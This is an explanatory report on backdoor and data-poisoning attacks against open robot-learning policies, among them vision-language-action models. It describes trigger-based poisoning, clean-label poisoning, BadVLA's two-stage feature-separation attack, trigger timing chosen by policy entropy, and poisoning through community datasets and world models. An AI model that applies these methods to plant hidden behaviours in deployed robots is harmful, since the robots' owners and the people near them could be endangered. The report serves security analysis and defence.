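# Backdoor and data-poisoning vulnerabilities of open robot-learning policies (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA)

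## How these robot policies are built and what a backdoor is

A robot-learning policy is a neural network that turns what a robot observes, usually camera images and the positions of its own joints, into movements of its arms and grippers. A person steers the robot through a task a few dozen times, often by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, so nobody has to program them. Since 2023, research groups and companies have published the code for several such policies, along with the trained weights for the larger ones, so laboratories and hobbyists can download one and train it further on a handful of new recordings. Five of the best known are ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA.

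The same openness lets strangers plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen cue appears. They can do this by altering the demonstrations, or by training a policy and then giving it away. One view is that any policy that learns by imitating recordings has this weakness, whatever its architecture, while another is that particular architectures add weaknesses of their own. The difference matters for defending a robot, because a safeguard that fits one architecture does little good if the weakness comes from the training method they all share.

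### Behaviour cloning

All five policies learn by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A demonstration is a sequence of time steps. For each step the recording holds an observation *o* (images, joint positions, perhaps a written instruction) and the action *a* that the human operator took. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\,\big]$$

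where *D* is the set of demonstrations, π_θ(*o*) is the policy's output for that observation, and ℓ measures how far the output lies from the recorded action. If the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, a common choice for ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, −log π_θ(*a* | *o*), which falls as the policy gives the recorded action more probability. No term in the formula checks whether the robot completed the task or hit something on the way. The recorded action counts as correct because somebody recorded it.

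The policies differ in what they use for ℓ and in the form of *a*. Four of them predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions generated together, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the next prediction. Chunks make movement smoother, but the robot acts on an old observation until it predicts again.

Actions can be absolute or delta. If a joint is at 45 degrees and should move to 50, the absolute action is 50 and the delta action is +5. In a chunk, offsets can be measured from the arm's position at the start of the chunk or from the previous action. *Action Representations*, a guide in the documentation of the robotics library LeRobot, distinguishes the two and uses "delta" only for the second. Starting at 45 degrees, the offsets 2.5, 4 and 5 mean 47.5, 49 and 50 degrees under the first convention and 47.5, 51.5 and 56.5 under the second. *Demystifying Action Space Design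 for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a study with over 13,000 trials on real robots, found both absolute and delta actions in the published literature.

### ACT

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) for delicate two-handed tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. ACT is a small network of about 80 million parameters that takes in four camera images and the 14 joint positions of two robot arms. It takes no written instruction, so each trained policy performs a single task. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025), which used ACT as a baseline, reports that the image encoder starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rest of the network starts from random weights, and training takes about five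 hours on one consumer graphics card.

ACT has the most direct action head of the five. It outputs 100 future actions at once, which cover two seconds at 50 actions per second. Each action is a list of 14 absolute joint targets, and training penalises the absolute difference between these targets and the recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues got worse results when they used delta joint positions instead.

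The policy predicts a new chunk at every time step, before the robot has finished the previous one, and the controller takes a weighted average of all the predictions, old and new, for the present moment. Most of the improvement came from chunking rather than averaging. With averaging switched off, Zhao and colleagues raised mean success in simulation from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100.

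One further part of ACT deals with the variability of human demonstrators, who never perform a task the same way twice. During training, a second network compresses each recorded chunk into a short "style variable" *z*, which the policy receives as an extra input. The loss is then

$$L = \lVert \hat a - a \rVert_1 + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid a, \bar o)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

where â is the predicted chunk, ō is the observation without its images, and the right-hand term, with β = 10, keeps *z* close to a standard normal distribution. In operation the second network is gone and *z* is always zero. The same observation therefore always produces the same chunk. Without this component, success after training on human demonstrations dropped from 35.3% to 2%.

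Fifty demonstrations, or about ten minutes of recorded movement, were enough for most of the tasks. ACT has become popular because it needs so little data. The page *ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers)* in the documentation for Hugging Face's LeRobot recommends it as the first model for newcomers.

### Diffusion Policy

A demonstrator pushing a block may go around it on the left one time and on the right the next. A network that outputs a single answer can produce a path between the two, which doesn't work. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method from image generators. The policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible chunk of actions. Different starting noise can lead to different, equally valid chunks.

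Training takes a recorded chunk *A*⁰, picks a noise level *k*, adds random noise ε^k of the matching strength, and asks the network to say what the noise was, given the observation *O*:

$$L = \big\lVert \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O,\; A^0 + \varepsilon^k,\; k) \big\rVert^2$$

In operation the policy runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise *A*^K and repeats

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\big(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)\big)$$

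which subtracts a portion of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh randomness; α, γ and σ follow a fixed schedule. Chi and colleagues used 100 such steps in simulation and 16 on real robots. The observation enters every step, but only as a condition. The network generates actions and never images.

The usual version of Diffusion Policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8 before it predicts again. It uses the two most recent observations, which combine camera images with the robot's state. Like ACT, it has no input for a written instruction. The denoising network has 256 million parameters in most of the simulated tasks and 67 million on the real robots. An image encoder adds 22 million in most setups. A transformer variant of the denoising network has 9 million parameters in most simulated tasks.

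The standard Diffusion Policy design has no pretrained components. On one simulated task, Chi and colleagues measured 94% success with an image encoder trained from scratch and 58% with the same encoder pretrained and frozen. A larger pretrained encoder had the highest success rate, 98%, when they let its weights change slowly during training. For the action format, absolute positions consistently worked better than velocity commands.

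### SmolVLA and π0

The other three policies, SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA, are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Each starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and adds the ability to act. Because the VLM handles language, one policy can take many instructions. This design is still standard. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) surveys recent VLAs and describes backbones of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly between 2 and 4 billion. Their action heads either generate continuous values by diffusion or flow matching or emit discrete tokens.

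SmolVLA and π0 both use flow matching. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined it to a pretrained VLM, and SmolVLA followed with a smaller model. Flow matching resembles diffusion in that it turns noise into actions, but it takes a straight path. For a recorded chunk *A* and random noise ε, training picks a point between the two,

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

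and teaches the network *v*_θ the direction and speed of travel from noise to action at that point:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

In operation the policy draws noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps of the form *A*^(τ+0.1) = *A*^τ + 0.1 · *v*_θ(*A*^τ, *o*). Suppose the recorded action is a single number, 0.8, and the noise happens to be −0.4. The velocity is then 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 each lead from −0.4 to 0.8. (Both papers print the target as ε − *A*. With the path and the update rule given here, that sign would push the noise away from the recorded action, so *A* − ε must be what they mean.)

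SmolVLA comes from a team led by Hugging Face and is small enough to train on a single graphics card. About 100 million of its 450 million parameters belong to the "action expert", which carries out flow matching. The rest are a shortened copy of SmolVLM-2, a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). Shukor and colleagues keep this copy frozen, so robot training changes the action expert but not the VLM. The model takes one or more camera images, an instruction and the robot's proprioceptive state as inputs. A single linear layer converts the state into one token, which passes through the VLM alongside the image and text tokens.

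SmolVLA predicts actions in chunks of 50. On real robots it executes the whole chunk before taking a new observation, while in simulation it takes a new observation after every action, so the same network is tested under rather different conditions. A flow-matching head can produce absolute or delta action values equally well, depending on the training data. The low-cost arms in the real-robot tests take position commands.

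The SmolVLA team pretrained the model on 481 robot datasets, containing about 22,900 demonstrations, that individual contributors had uploaded to Hugging Face's public site. They filtered the datasets by robot type, number of demonstrations, general quality and frame coverage, and used another model to rewrite the task descriptions, many of which were vague or missing.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters: 3 billion in a VLM called PaliGemma and 300 million in an action expert. It takes two or three images, an instruction and the joint angles. Here the joint angles take a different route from the one in SmolVLA. They go to the action expert, and the model's attention pattern stops the image and text tokens from drawing on them, which keeps the VLM's inputs close to those of its original training.

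π0 was trained on over 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations, most of them the company's own; open datasets made up 9.1% of the mixture. Further training on 5 to 100 or more hours of selected data adapts the model to a particular task. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, but takes a new observation after executing 16 of them on slower robots (0.8 seconds) or 25 on faster ones (0.5 seconds). Black and colleagues tried ACT's method of averaging overlapping action chunks but dropped it because it hurt performance.

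People who download π0 may not run it that way. The Hugging Face configuration file for LeRobot's version sets both the chunk length and the number of executed actions to 50. According to LeRobot's documentation, this version uses absolute actions by default, with offsets from the robot's current position as an option. An attack or defence reported for "π0" may therefore have been tested on a policy that runs two or three times as long between observations as the original.

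### OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the largest of the five models, at 7 billion parameters, and the one with the fewest inputs. The model receives one camera image and one written instruction. It does not receive proprioceptive state or earlier images, and the paper lists both among its limitations. An attacker who wants to use the arm's starting position as a trigger must therefore rely on what the camera shows of the arm. Some later work uses a modified model, to which this constraint may not apply. For instance, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, which makes six changes to the architecture and outputs continuous actions instead of tokens.

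OpenVLA represents robot actions as tokens, the units a language model uses for text. Its backbone, a VLM called Prismatic, combines two image encoders with the language model Llama 2. Each action consists of seven numbers that specify the change in the gripper's position and orientation and whether it opens or closes. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token. If that range were −2 to +2 centimetres per step for movement along one axis, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The 256 action tokens replace the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary.

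Training then works as it does for a language model. OpenVLA predicts seven tokens one after another, and the loss is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability it gave to each correct token. Training updated all the weights, including those of the image encoders, on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection pooled from many laboratories. The policy predicts one delta action at a time, without chunking, and makes about six predictions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

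### The five compared

Most of the attack studies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a single robot arm moves household objects. Its four suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects appear, Goal varies what the robot should do with them, and Long has tasks with several steps. Each trial counts as either a success or a failure.

Shukor and colleagues report average success rates on LIBERO of 87.3% for SmolVLA, 86.0% for π0, 76.5% for OpenVLA and 72.4% for Diffusion Policy. Success rates are much lower on the Long suite, where, even without an attack, OpenVLA completes 53.7% of its trials and Diffusion Policy 50.5%.

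| Policy | Parameters | Inputs | Pretrained parts | Action head | Actions predicted / executed per prediction | Absolute or delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | about 80 million | 4 images, joint positions | Image encoder | Direct regression | 100 / 1, averaged with earlier predictions | Absolute joint targets |
| Diffusion Policy | 67 or 256 million, plus 22 million for images | Images and robot state from 2 time steps | None | Diffusion | 16 / usually 8 | Absolute positions |
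| SmolVLA | 450 million | Images, instruction, proprioceptive state | VLM (frozen); action expert on community robot data | Flow matching | 50 / 50 on real robots, 1 in simulation | Either; real test arms take position commands |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 2–3 images, instruction, joint angles | VLM; then the whole model on robot data | Flow matching | 50 / 16 or 25 | Either; LeRobot's version defaults to absolute |
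| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 1 image, instruction | VLM; then the whole model on robot data | Discrete tokens | 1 / 1 | Delta gripper movement |

### Backdoors and the people who plant them

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a policy during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger might be an object on the table, a word in the instruction or an unusual starting position of the arm. When the trigger is absent, the policy works about as well as one with no backdoor, so an owner who tests the robot on its normal tasks finds nothing wrong.

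Backdoor attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack makes the task fail in any way, as in *BadVLA* (2025), where a single visual trigger sends the robot off course. A targeted attack makes the robot do something the attacker chose, which is harder to achieve and potentially much more dangerous. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors in VLAs mostly caused plain failure or one fixed behaviour, and adds an attack that aims to produce long action sequences chosen by the attacker.

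A backdoor is planted during training, whereas an adversarial attack targets a finished policy whose training was not tampered with. The adversarial attacker looks for an input that makes the policy go wrong, such as a printed patch with a computed pattern placed in the camera's view. Only some methods need the policy's internal gradients to compute the pattern. Jailbreaks, which word an instruction so that a VLA carries out a command it should refuse, also work on a finished policy. A backdoor trigger does not have to be computed at run time. It can be an ordinary mug, because the policy learned to respond to the mug during training.

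A backdoor and ordinary confusion may look identical on video, since in both cases an object appears and the robot fails. To tell them apart, researchers can show the same object to a policy trained in the same way on clean data. If that policy also fails, the object confuses robots in general, and the failure is not evidence of a backdoor.

The poisoning rate is the share of training demonstrations that an attacker has altered. The number of demonstrations this represents depends on the size of the dataset. For an ACT policy trained on 50 demonstrations, one altered demonstration is 2%. The LIBERO training set that Shukor and colleagues used has 1,693 demonstrations, so 1% is about 17. In SmolVLA's pretraining data, 1% would be about 229.

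What the attacker controls matters at least as much. A data-only attacker can alter demonstrations and, for example, upload them to a public site, but must then wait for someone else to train on them. The victim chooses the architecture, the loss function and the length of training. A training-control attacker can choose all of these, and trains or modifies the policy before distributing it. *BadVLA* assumes that the attacker is a company that trains models for customers. Its method trains the model in stages, separating trigger recognition from the robot's task, which can't be done by editing demonstrations alone. Another attack, TrojanRobot, adds a separate malicious component to the VLA.

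A user who downloads a VLA usually trains it further on new demonstrations, which may weaken a backdoor that an attacker planted during the original training. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) criticises *BadVLA* for assuming that the attacker also controls this later training, and studies an attacker whose access ends when the model is released.

Researchers label these cases inconsistently. *AttackVLA* classifies all earlier VLA backdoors as data poisoning, while *State Backdoor* (2026) describes earlier ones as needing access to the training pipeline. Both descriptions can be true of the same attack, since someone who runs the training can also supply poisoned data. But the term "data poisoning" in a paper's title or abstract does not establish that someone could carry out the attack just by uploading data. Readers have to check the experimental setup to find out.

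### Measuring success for the attacker

Papers summarise an attack by its attack success rate, or ASR. For a targeted attack the natural definition is the share of triggered trials in which the robot does what the attacker chose, and a robot that merely drops the cup does not count. For untargeted attacks two definitions are in use, and they can disagree badly. Write *S*_clean for the policy's success rate without the trigger and *S*_trigger for its success rate with it. The raw failure rate is

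$$\text{ASR}_{\text{raw}} = 1 - S_{\text{trigger}}$$

and the relative drop is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{trigger}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If a policy succeeds half the time with or without the trigger, the trigger has no effect. The raw failure rate still gives an ASR of 1 − 0.5 = 50%, while the relative drop in success gives (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0%. The two figures are much closer for a strong policy. If the trigger cuts success from 95% to 5%, they are 95% and 94.7%.

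Raw ASR therefore overstates how well attacks work on weak policies and hard tasks, and it is only informative alongside the clean success rate. OpenVLA's clean success rate on LIBERO's Long suite is 53.7%, so a trigger with no effect would still score an ASR of 46.3% there.

The relative drop has problems too. It is undefined when clean success is zero, negative if the robot does better with the trigger present, and noisy when clean success is low. Shukor and colleagues ran ten trials per task on LIBERO, or 100 per suite. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the relative drop would then have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, if the trials are independent. The result also depends on which policy's clean success rate is used. The backdoored policy's own rate isolates the effect of the trigger, whereas the rate of a policy trained on clean data mixes in any general damage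 from the poisoning.

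## The view that every policy learned from demonstrations shares the weakness

The argument that these policies share a weakness does not depend on their architecture, because it starts from the behaviour-cloning loss, which treats every recorded action as correct. If a few demonstrations show the arm dropping a screw whenever a particular mug is on the table, the loss favours learning that behaviour as much as learning the rest of the task.

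### Why a small poisoned share can be enough

Let *p* be the share of training time steps that contain the trigger. The behaviour-cloning loss then splits into a clean part and a triggered part:

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\big] \;+\; p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trig}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(\tilde o),\,a^\ast)\big]$$

Here õ is an observation that contains the trigger, and *a*\* is the action the attacker wants. A policy that can distinguish õ from *o* doesn't have to trade one part off against the other. It can act as usual on clean observations, which leaves the clean part unchanged, and output *a*\* when the trigger appears, which brings the triggered part close to zero.

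Suppose 2% of the time steps carry the trigger, the average loss on clean steps is 0.5, and the policy gives the attacker's action a probability of 1% on triggered steps. The loss on each triggered step is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and the average loss over all steps is 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.58. If the policy learns to give the attacker's action a probability of 90% on triggered steps, the average falls to 0.49, a reduction of about 15%, with no change in the loss on clean steps.

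A smaller *p* means that learning the trigger reduces the training loss by less, but it doesn't move the minimum. Real training stops short of the minimum, so a policy may not learn a very rare trigger. But a single ten-second demonstration recorded at 50 steps per second contributes 500 time steps, and if the attacker has altered them consistently, they all train the policy toward the same behavior.

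The choice of ℓ makes little difference here. With ACT's absolute error, the best output for an observation is the median of the actions recorded with it. OpenVLA's cross-entropy trains the policy to predict actions at their recorded frequencies, and diffusion and flow matching train it to sample from the recorded distribution. If every triggered observation is paired with the attacker's action, all of these losses teach the policy to output that action.

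Zhang, Zeng and colleagues describe this mechanism as a shortcut in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026). The trigger predicts the attacker's behaviour so well that the policy learns to associate the two, while still responding normally to clean observations. The argument assumes that the trigger reaches the policy through one of its inputs and that enough clean demonstrations remain to teach the normal task.

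### Clean-label poisoning of a driving policy

An attacker doesn't have to change the recorded actions. Kalra, Datta and colleagues tested a clean-label attack in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025). The attacker finds time steps where the demonstrator already did what the attacker wants and adds the trigger only to those images, so every action in the dataset remains a sensible response to the scene.

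The experiments used Car Racing, a simple driving simulator with small colour images and five possible actions (do nothing, accelerate, turn left, turn right and brake). A reinforcement-learning agent supplied the demonstrations, and a small convolutional network learned from them by plain behaviour cloning. The main trigger was a small red patch added to some of the images in which the agent accelerated.

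With the patch in 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, the policy accelerated almost every time the patch appeared. Kalra and colleagues call the share of these appearances in which the policy accelerated the backdoor control rate, which is an ASR for a targeted attack. By the loss argument, this attack should be hard, because the policy can already use the road ahead to decide when to accelerate, so learning the patch as well reduces the loss only a little. The attack may have worked because a patch that always looks the same is easier to recognise than the shape of a road.

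Over ten training runs, policies with the red-patch backdoor accelerated on 96% of patched images, and policies with a fixed patch of random noise did so on 80%. The baseline was 31% for policies trained on clean data, because a car on a racetrack often accelerates anyway. In a separate comparison, policies with a backdoor triggered by a slight colour shift in part of the image accelerated on 88% of images with the trigger. The noise and colour-shift triggers, which are subtler than the red patch, gave almost full control once they appeared in 20–25% of the acceleration images.

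Ordinary driving did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the average reward was 839 for the red-patch policies and 841 for the clean ones. The red-patch policies' reward stayed near that level until the patch was in 70–80% of the acceleration images used for training, then fell sharply, and collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the poisoned correlations had come to dominate the data. A simpler explanation for the collapse at 100% is that the policy had never seen an unpatched image paired with acceleration, so it had not learned to accelerate without the patch.

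The last experiment concerned timing. A forced burst of acceleration does no harm on a straight but can ruin the run on a bend, so it matters when the attacker shows the trigger. With a budget of 100 triggered time steps, one simulated attacker chose the moments at random. Another used the policy's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o),$$

which is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. This attacker showed the trigger only when entropy was low and the policy was about to do something other than accelerate.

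Random timing lowered the average reward for the red-patch policy from 833 to 795. Entropy-based timing drove it down to −4,732. For the noise patch the rewards were 858 with no attack, 842 with random timing and 577 with entropy-based timing. The standard error on the −4,732 is 1,179 over 100 runs, which implies an enormous spread, so the average doesn't describe a typical drive. Still, the same backdoor did very little harm at random moments and a great deal at well-chosen ones, which a control rate alone would not reveal. (The paper's discussion says the attack strikes when the policy is uncertain. Its method does the opposite and picks moments when the policy is sure.)

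Zhang and colleagues poisoned demonstrations for two commercial robot arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, without changing the training procedure. Their setup is much closer to the policies in this report than a driving game with five actions is. The policy was apparently ACT, since they cite the ACT paper for it. They altered five demonstrations, a poisoning rate of 10%, so that the arm dropped an item while lifting it whenever a common workshop object was in view.

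Each arm performed two tasks, sorting screws by colour and collecting parts from a table. The attack succeeded in 8 to 10 of the 10 triggered runs for each combination of arm and task, and in 36 of 40 overall. Without the trigger, the robots completed the task in 37 of 40 runs. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for a policy trained on clean data, so it's unclear how much the poisoning reduced ordinary performance. But confusion about an unfamiliar object is unlikely to make a robot carry out the attacker's chosen failure so consistently.

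### BadVLA: a backdoor built by the trainer

*BadVLA* does not depend on a rare link between trigger and action in the demonstrations. It divides a VLA into a perception module (which turns images into internal features), a backbone and an action head. The attacker trains in two stages.

The perception module comes first. The attacker keeps a frozen copy of the original model, *f*_ref, and minimises

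$$L_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(\tilde x_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where *x* is a clean input and x̃ is the same input with the trigger added. The part before the minus sign keeps the features of clean images close to those of the original model. The part after it rewards the module for pushing the features of triggered images as far away as possible, and α sets the balance. Before this stage the features of a clean image and its triggered version had a cosine similarity of 0.98, which means they were nearly identical. Afterwards the similarity was 0.21.

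The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action head on clean demonstrations with the ordinary loss. These parts learn the task well, but only from the features of clean images. When the trigger appears, the perception module produces features unlike those used in training, and their output becomes incoherent. In the recorded trajectories, the arm starts normally, drifts off its path and fails to grasp the object.

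This exposes another gap in behaviour cloning, whose loss does not constrain how a policy acts on observations unlike those in the demonstrations. Someone who controls training can choose which observations fall in that unconstrained region. The attack is untargeted because the policy has not been taught what to do there.

The main experiments used four OpenVLA variants, one for each LIBERO suite, and three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Across all twelve combinations, the backdoored policies completed 93–100% of trials without the trigger and 0–5% with it. The triggers' visual distraction can't explain this drop, since unattacked policies completed at least 93% of trials with the same triggers in view. These variants are much stronger than the original OpenVLA, and completed about 96% of trials on the Long suite before the attack.

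*BadVLA* computes its attack success rate in a way of its own:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \Big(1 - \frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{S^{\text{base}}_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{S^{\text{base}}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

The rates marked "base" are for the unattacked policy. The ASR formula multiplies the drop in success under the trigger by the share of ordinary performance that the backdoored policy has kept. On the Goal suite, for example, the pixel block made every trial fail, but the reported ASR is 96.6% because clean success fell from 98.3% to 95.0%. The averages over the four suites were 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick.

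A smaller test used SpatialVLA, another open VLA, on three tasks in the simulator SimplerEnv. Success with the trigger fell to zero on all three, from 70% without it. The reported rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests very few trials per task.

Removing the term that separates triggered from clean features cut the method's average attack success rate from 98.8% to 1.2%. Removing the term that holds clean features in place lowered average clean success to 74.2%. Skipping the second stage left the policy unable to do anything.

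*BadVLA* also reports that the backdoor survived image compression, added noise and further training on a different LIBERO suite. After this training, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71% to 100% on the new suites. The low values reflect weaker clean performance after retraining, and the ASR formula implies that every trial with the trigger still failed.

The paper describes its attack as "architecture-agnostic", but its experiments cover only two families of VLAs, both in simulation, so the claim is more a prediction than a demonstrated result. ACT and Diffusion Policy also have image encoders that an attacker could train and freeze separately, but the experiments did not include either policy.

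A more important restriction is that BadVLA requires full access to the model's weights, so only a training-control attacker could carry it out. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large pretrained models, therefore classifies BadVLA as an attack on the model itself.

For comparison, the paper also tested ordinary data poisoning. It added a fixed visual trigger to some images, paired them with random actions, and trained as usual. The resulting policies completed 0% of trials on every suite, with or without the trigger. This is weak evidence against the idea that any cloned policy will learn a backdoor from its data, because that idea concerns a consistent link between a cue and an action, and random actions provide no such link. The total loss of clean performance is also strange, since a small poisoned share should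 leave it nearly untouched. Something in the setup broke the policy as a whole, so we can infer little from the result about what a more careful data-only attacker could achieve.

### The open supply of data and models

How much a shared weakness matters depends on who has access to the demonstrations. Hobbyists and many laboratories share them mainly through LeRobot. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, count more than 16,000 datasets from over 2,200 contributors in its shared format as of September 2025. More than half came from the SO-100 and SO-101, 3D-printable arms that cost about €225 each. The same library trains ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0 and SmolVLA, so a poisoned dataset in this format could be used to train any of the four. The library can also stream a dataset during training, so users don't need to download all of it first.

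SmolVLA is the clearest example of a policy that depends on strangers for its robot training data. It was pretrained on 481 community datasets, which average about 48 demonstrations each. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, needed only three poisoned demonstrations alongside 320 clean ones for a trigger-word attack on the model. Five poisoned datasets of average size would make up about the same proportion of the pretraining data, though nobody has tested whether the attack works at that scale.

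Shukor and colleagues had a model rewrite the task descriptions, which might have stopped some attacks by accident. The rewriting could easily have removed a stray trigger word, but not a trigger object in the camera images.

*MolmoAct2* (2026), a newer model, draws on even more contributors. It takes 1,222 public LeRobot datasets from 377 users and filters them in four stages. The filter rejects corrupt or badly structured data, removes recordings that look like evaluation runs, checks licences, and automatically scores the quality of three sampled demonstrations per dataset. If the three are chosen at random and one demonstration in 50 is poisoned, the sample will include a poisoned one 6% of the time. Even then, the filter averages the three scores, and a clean-label poisoned demonstration would have nothing wrong with its movements.

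An attacker would find it harder to get poisoned data into Open X-Embodiment, the laboratory collection behind OpenVLA, than onto a site where anyone can open an account. Poisoning 1% of the demonstrations that OpenVLA used would also mean poisoning 9,700 of them. The pretrained language and vision models inside a VLA are harder to examine. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that roboticists often cannot see everything that went into them, and warns that a VLA could inherit a backdoor from its language model.

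Hugging Face's checks on uploads are for malicious code. According to its *Malware Scanning*, a scanner examines every file each time someone changes a repository. Model files also go through a scanner from the security company JFrog, according to *Third-party scanner*. *Pickle Scanning* describes a further check for pickle, a common format for model weights that can run code when someone opens the file. This check lists the code modules that each pickle file imports. *Pickle Scanning* also advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust.

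These pages describe no check on what the demonstrations teach or how a policy behaves. A backdoor consists of ordinary images and numbers, so a malware scanner won't detect it. Switching to a file format that cannot run code doesn't help either, because the backdoor is in the values of the weights.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone poisoning a public robot dataset to plant a backdoor. The known examples are researchers' experiments. This is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor is hard to notice and few people are looking for one.

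The nearest real incident was an attack on the hosting site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines in July. The intruder stole credentials from that machine and reached several internal clusters, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. In April, the OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) listed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through LeRobot and had no patch at the time. Both cases involved conventional software attacks, but an intruder with that kind of access might be able to alter data or weights directly.

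### Poisoning through generated data

Some laboratories now expand their demonstration datasets with world models, networks that predict what a camera would see next and can therefore generate new training data. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, study an attacker who supplies demonstrations that look safe and are safe to train on directly. The attacker has slightly altered the video frames, but the changes take effect only when the customer feeds the frames to a world model, which then generates dangerous demonstrations. The behaviour-cloning loss is computed the same way for generated and recorded actions, so a policy trained on the result should learn the dangerous behaviour.

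The experiments establish only part of that chain. Rathbun and colleagues used Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a text-controlled world model that generates a video from a starting image and a written request. They tried to make it show a robot doing something dangerous, such as putting a metal fork on a plate meant for the microwave. They tested nine objects and judged the videos by eye. The attack worked in 42% of the videos on average when the request was vague and the camera angle unfamiliar, but in only 4% when the request was specific and the angle familiar.

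They did not train a VLA on these videos. The world model sometimes showed objects suddenly appearing, and the separate network that estimates the robot's actions from video did not generalize to the new scenes. For VLAs, the attack therefore remains a proof of concept at the data level.

The attack did produce a working backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error inside the world model. It made the world model's predictions degrade unless the policy chose a particular action, so the policy learned to choose that action when the trigger was present. The poisoning corrupted 5% of the starting states in a simple navigation task. The poisoned policies did as well as unpoisoned ones without the trigger, but tended to head for the lower right-hand corner when it was present. This supports the worry about world models, but it isn't evidence about behaviour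 cloning.

The attacker also needs to know the world model's internals well enough to compute gradients. Rathbun and colleagues consider this realistic because large world models are so expensive to train that most laboratories will use a public one. They argue that their attack is harder to detect than direct poisoning, because someone who inspects a directly poisoned dataset can see the dangerous movements. That is true of attacks that change the actions, but Kalra and colleagues got nearly full control of their driving policy with no wrong actions in the data.

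### Shared exposure is not equal exposure

Even if the loss argument is right about every policy, some policies may be easier to attack than others. The argument shows that a backdoor lowers the loss, but it doesn't establish how many poisoned demonstrations a given policy needs or how reliably the robot will then carry out a long sequence of movements.

*BadVLA* gives three reasons why an attacker who can alter only the training data may struggle. Robot tasks run for hundreds of steps, over which a small disturbance may fade. Vision, language and action are closely entangled in a VLA, so controlling one input may not control the movement. Poisoned demonstrations that work across many situations are also laborious to make. The SmolVLA attack shows that these obstacles do not always stop such an attacker, and *State Backdoor* also assumes an attacker who can alter the data but not the training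 process. But Bühler and Schutera say that tests on other models are needed to tell whether so few poisoned demonstrations suffice for VLAs in general or only for SmolVLA in their setup.

The poisoning rates in these studies don't show which policies are more vulnerable. Kalra and colleagues altered 2.31% of the images in a driving game, while Zhang and colleagues altered 10% of the demonstrations for a real robot arm. The policies, tasks, triggers and attackers' goals all differ, and neither figure shows the lowest rate that would have worked in the other study. A fair ranking would require testing several policies with the same poisoned data and trigger.

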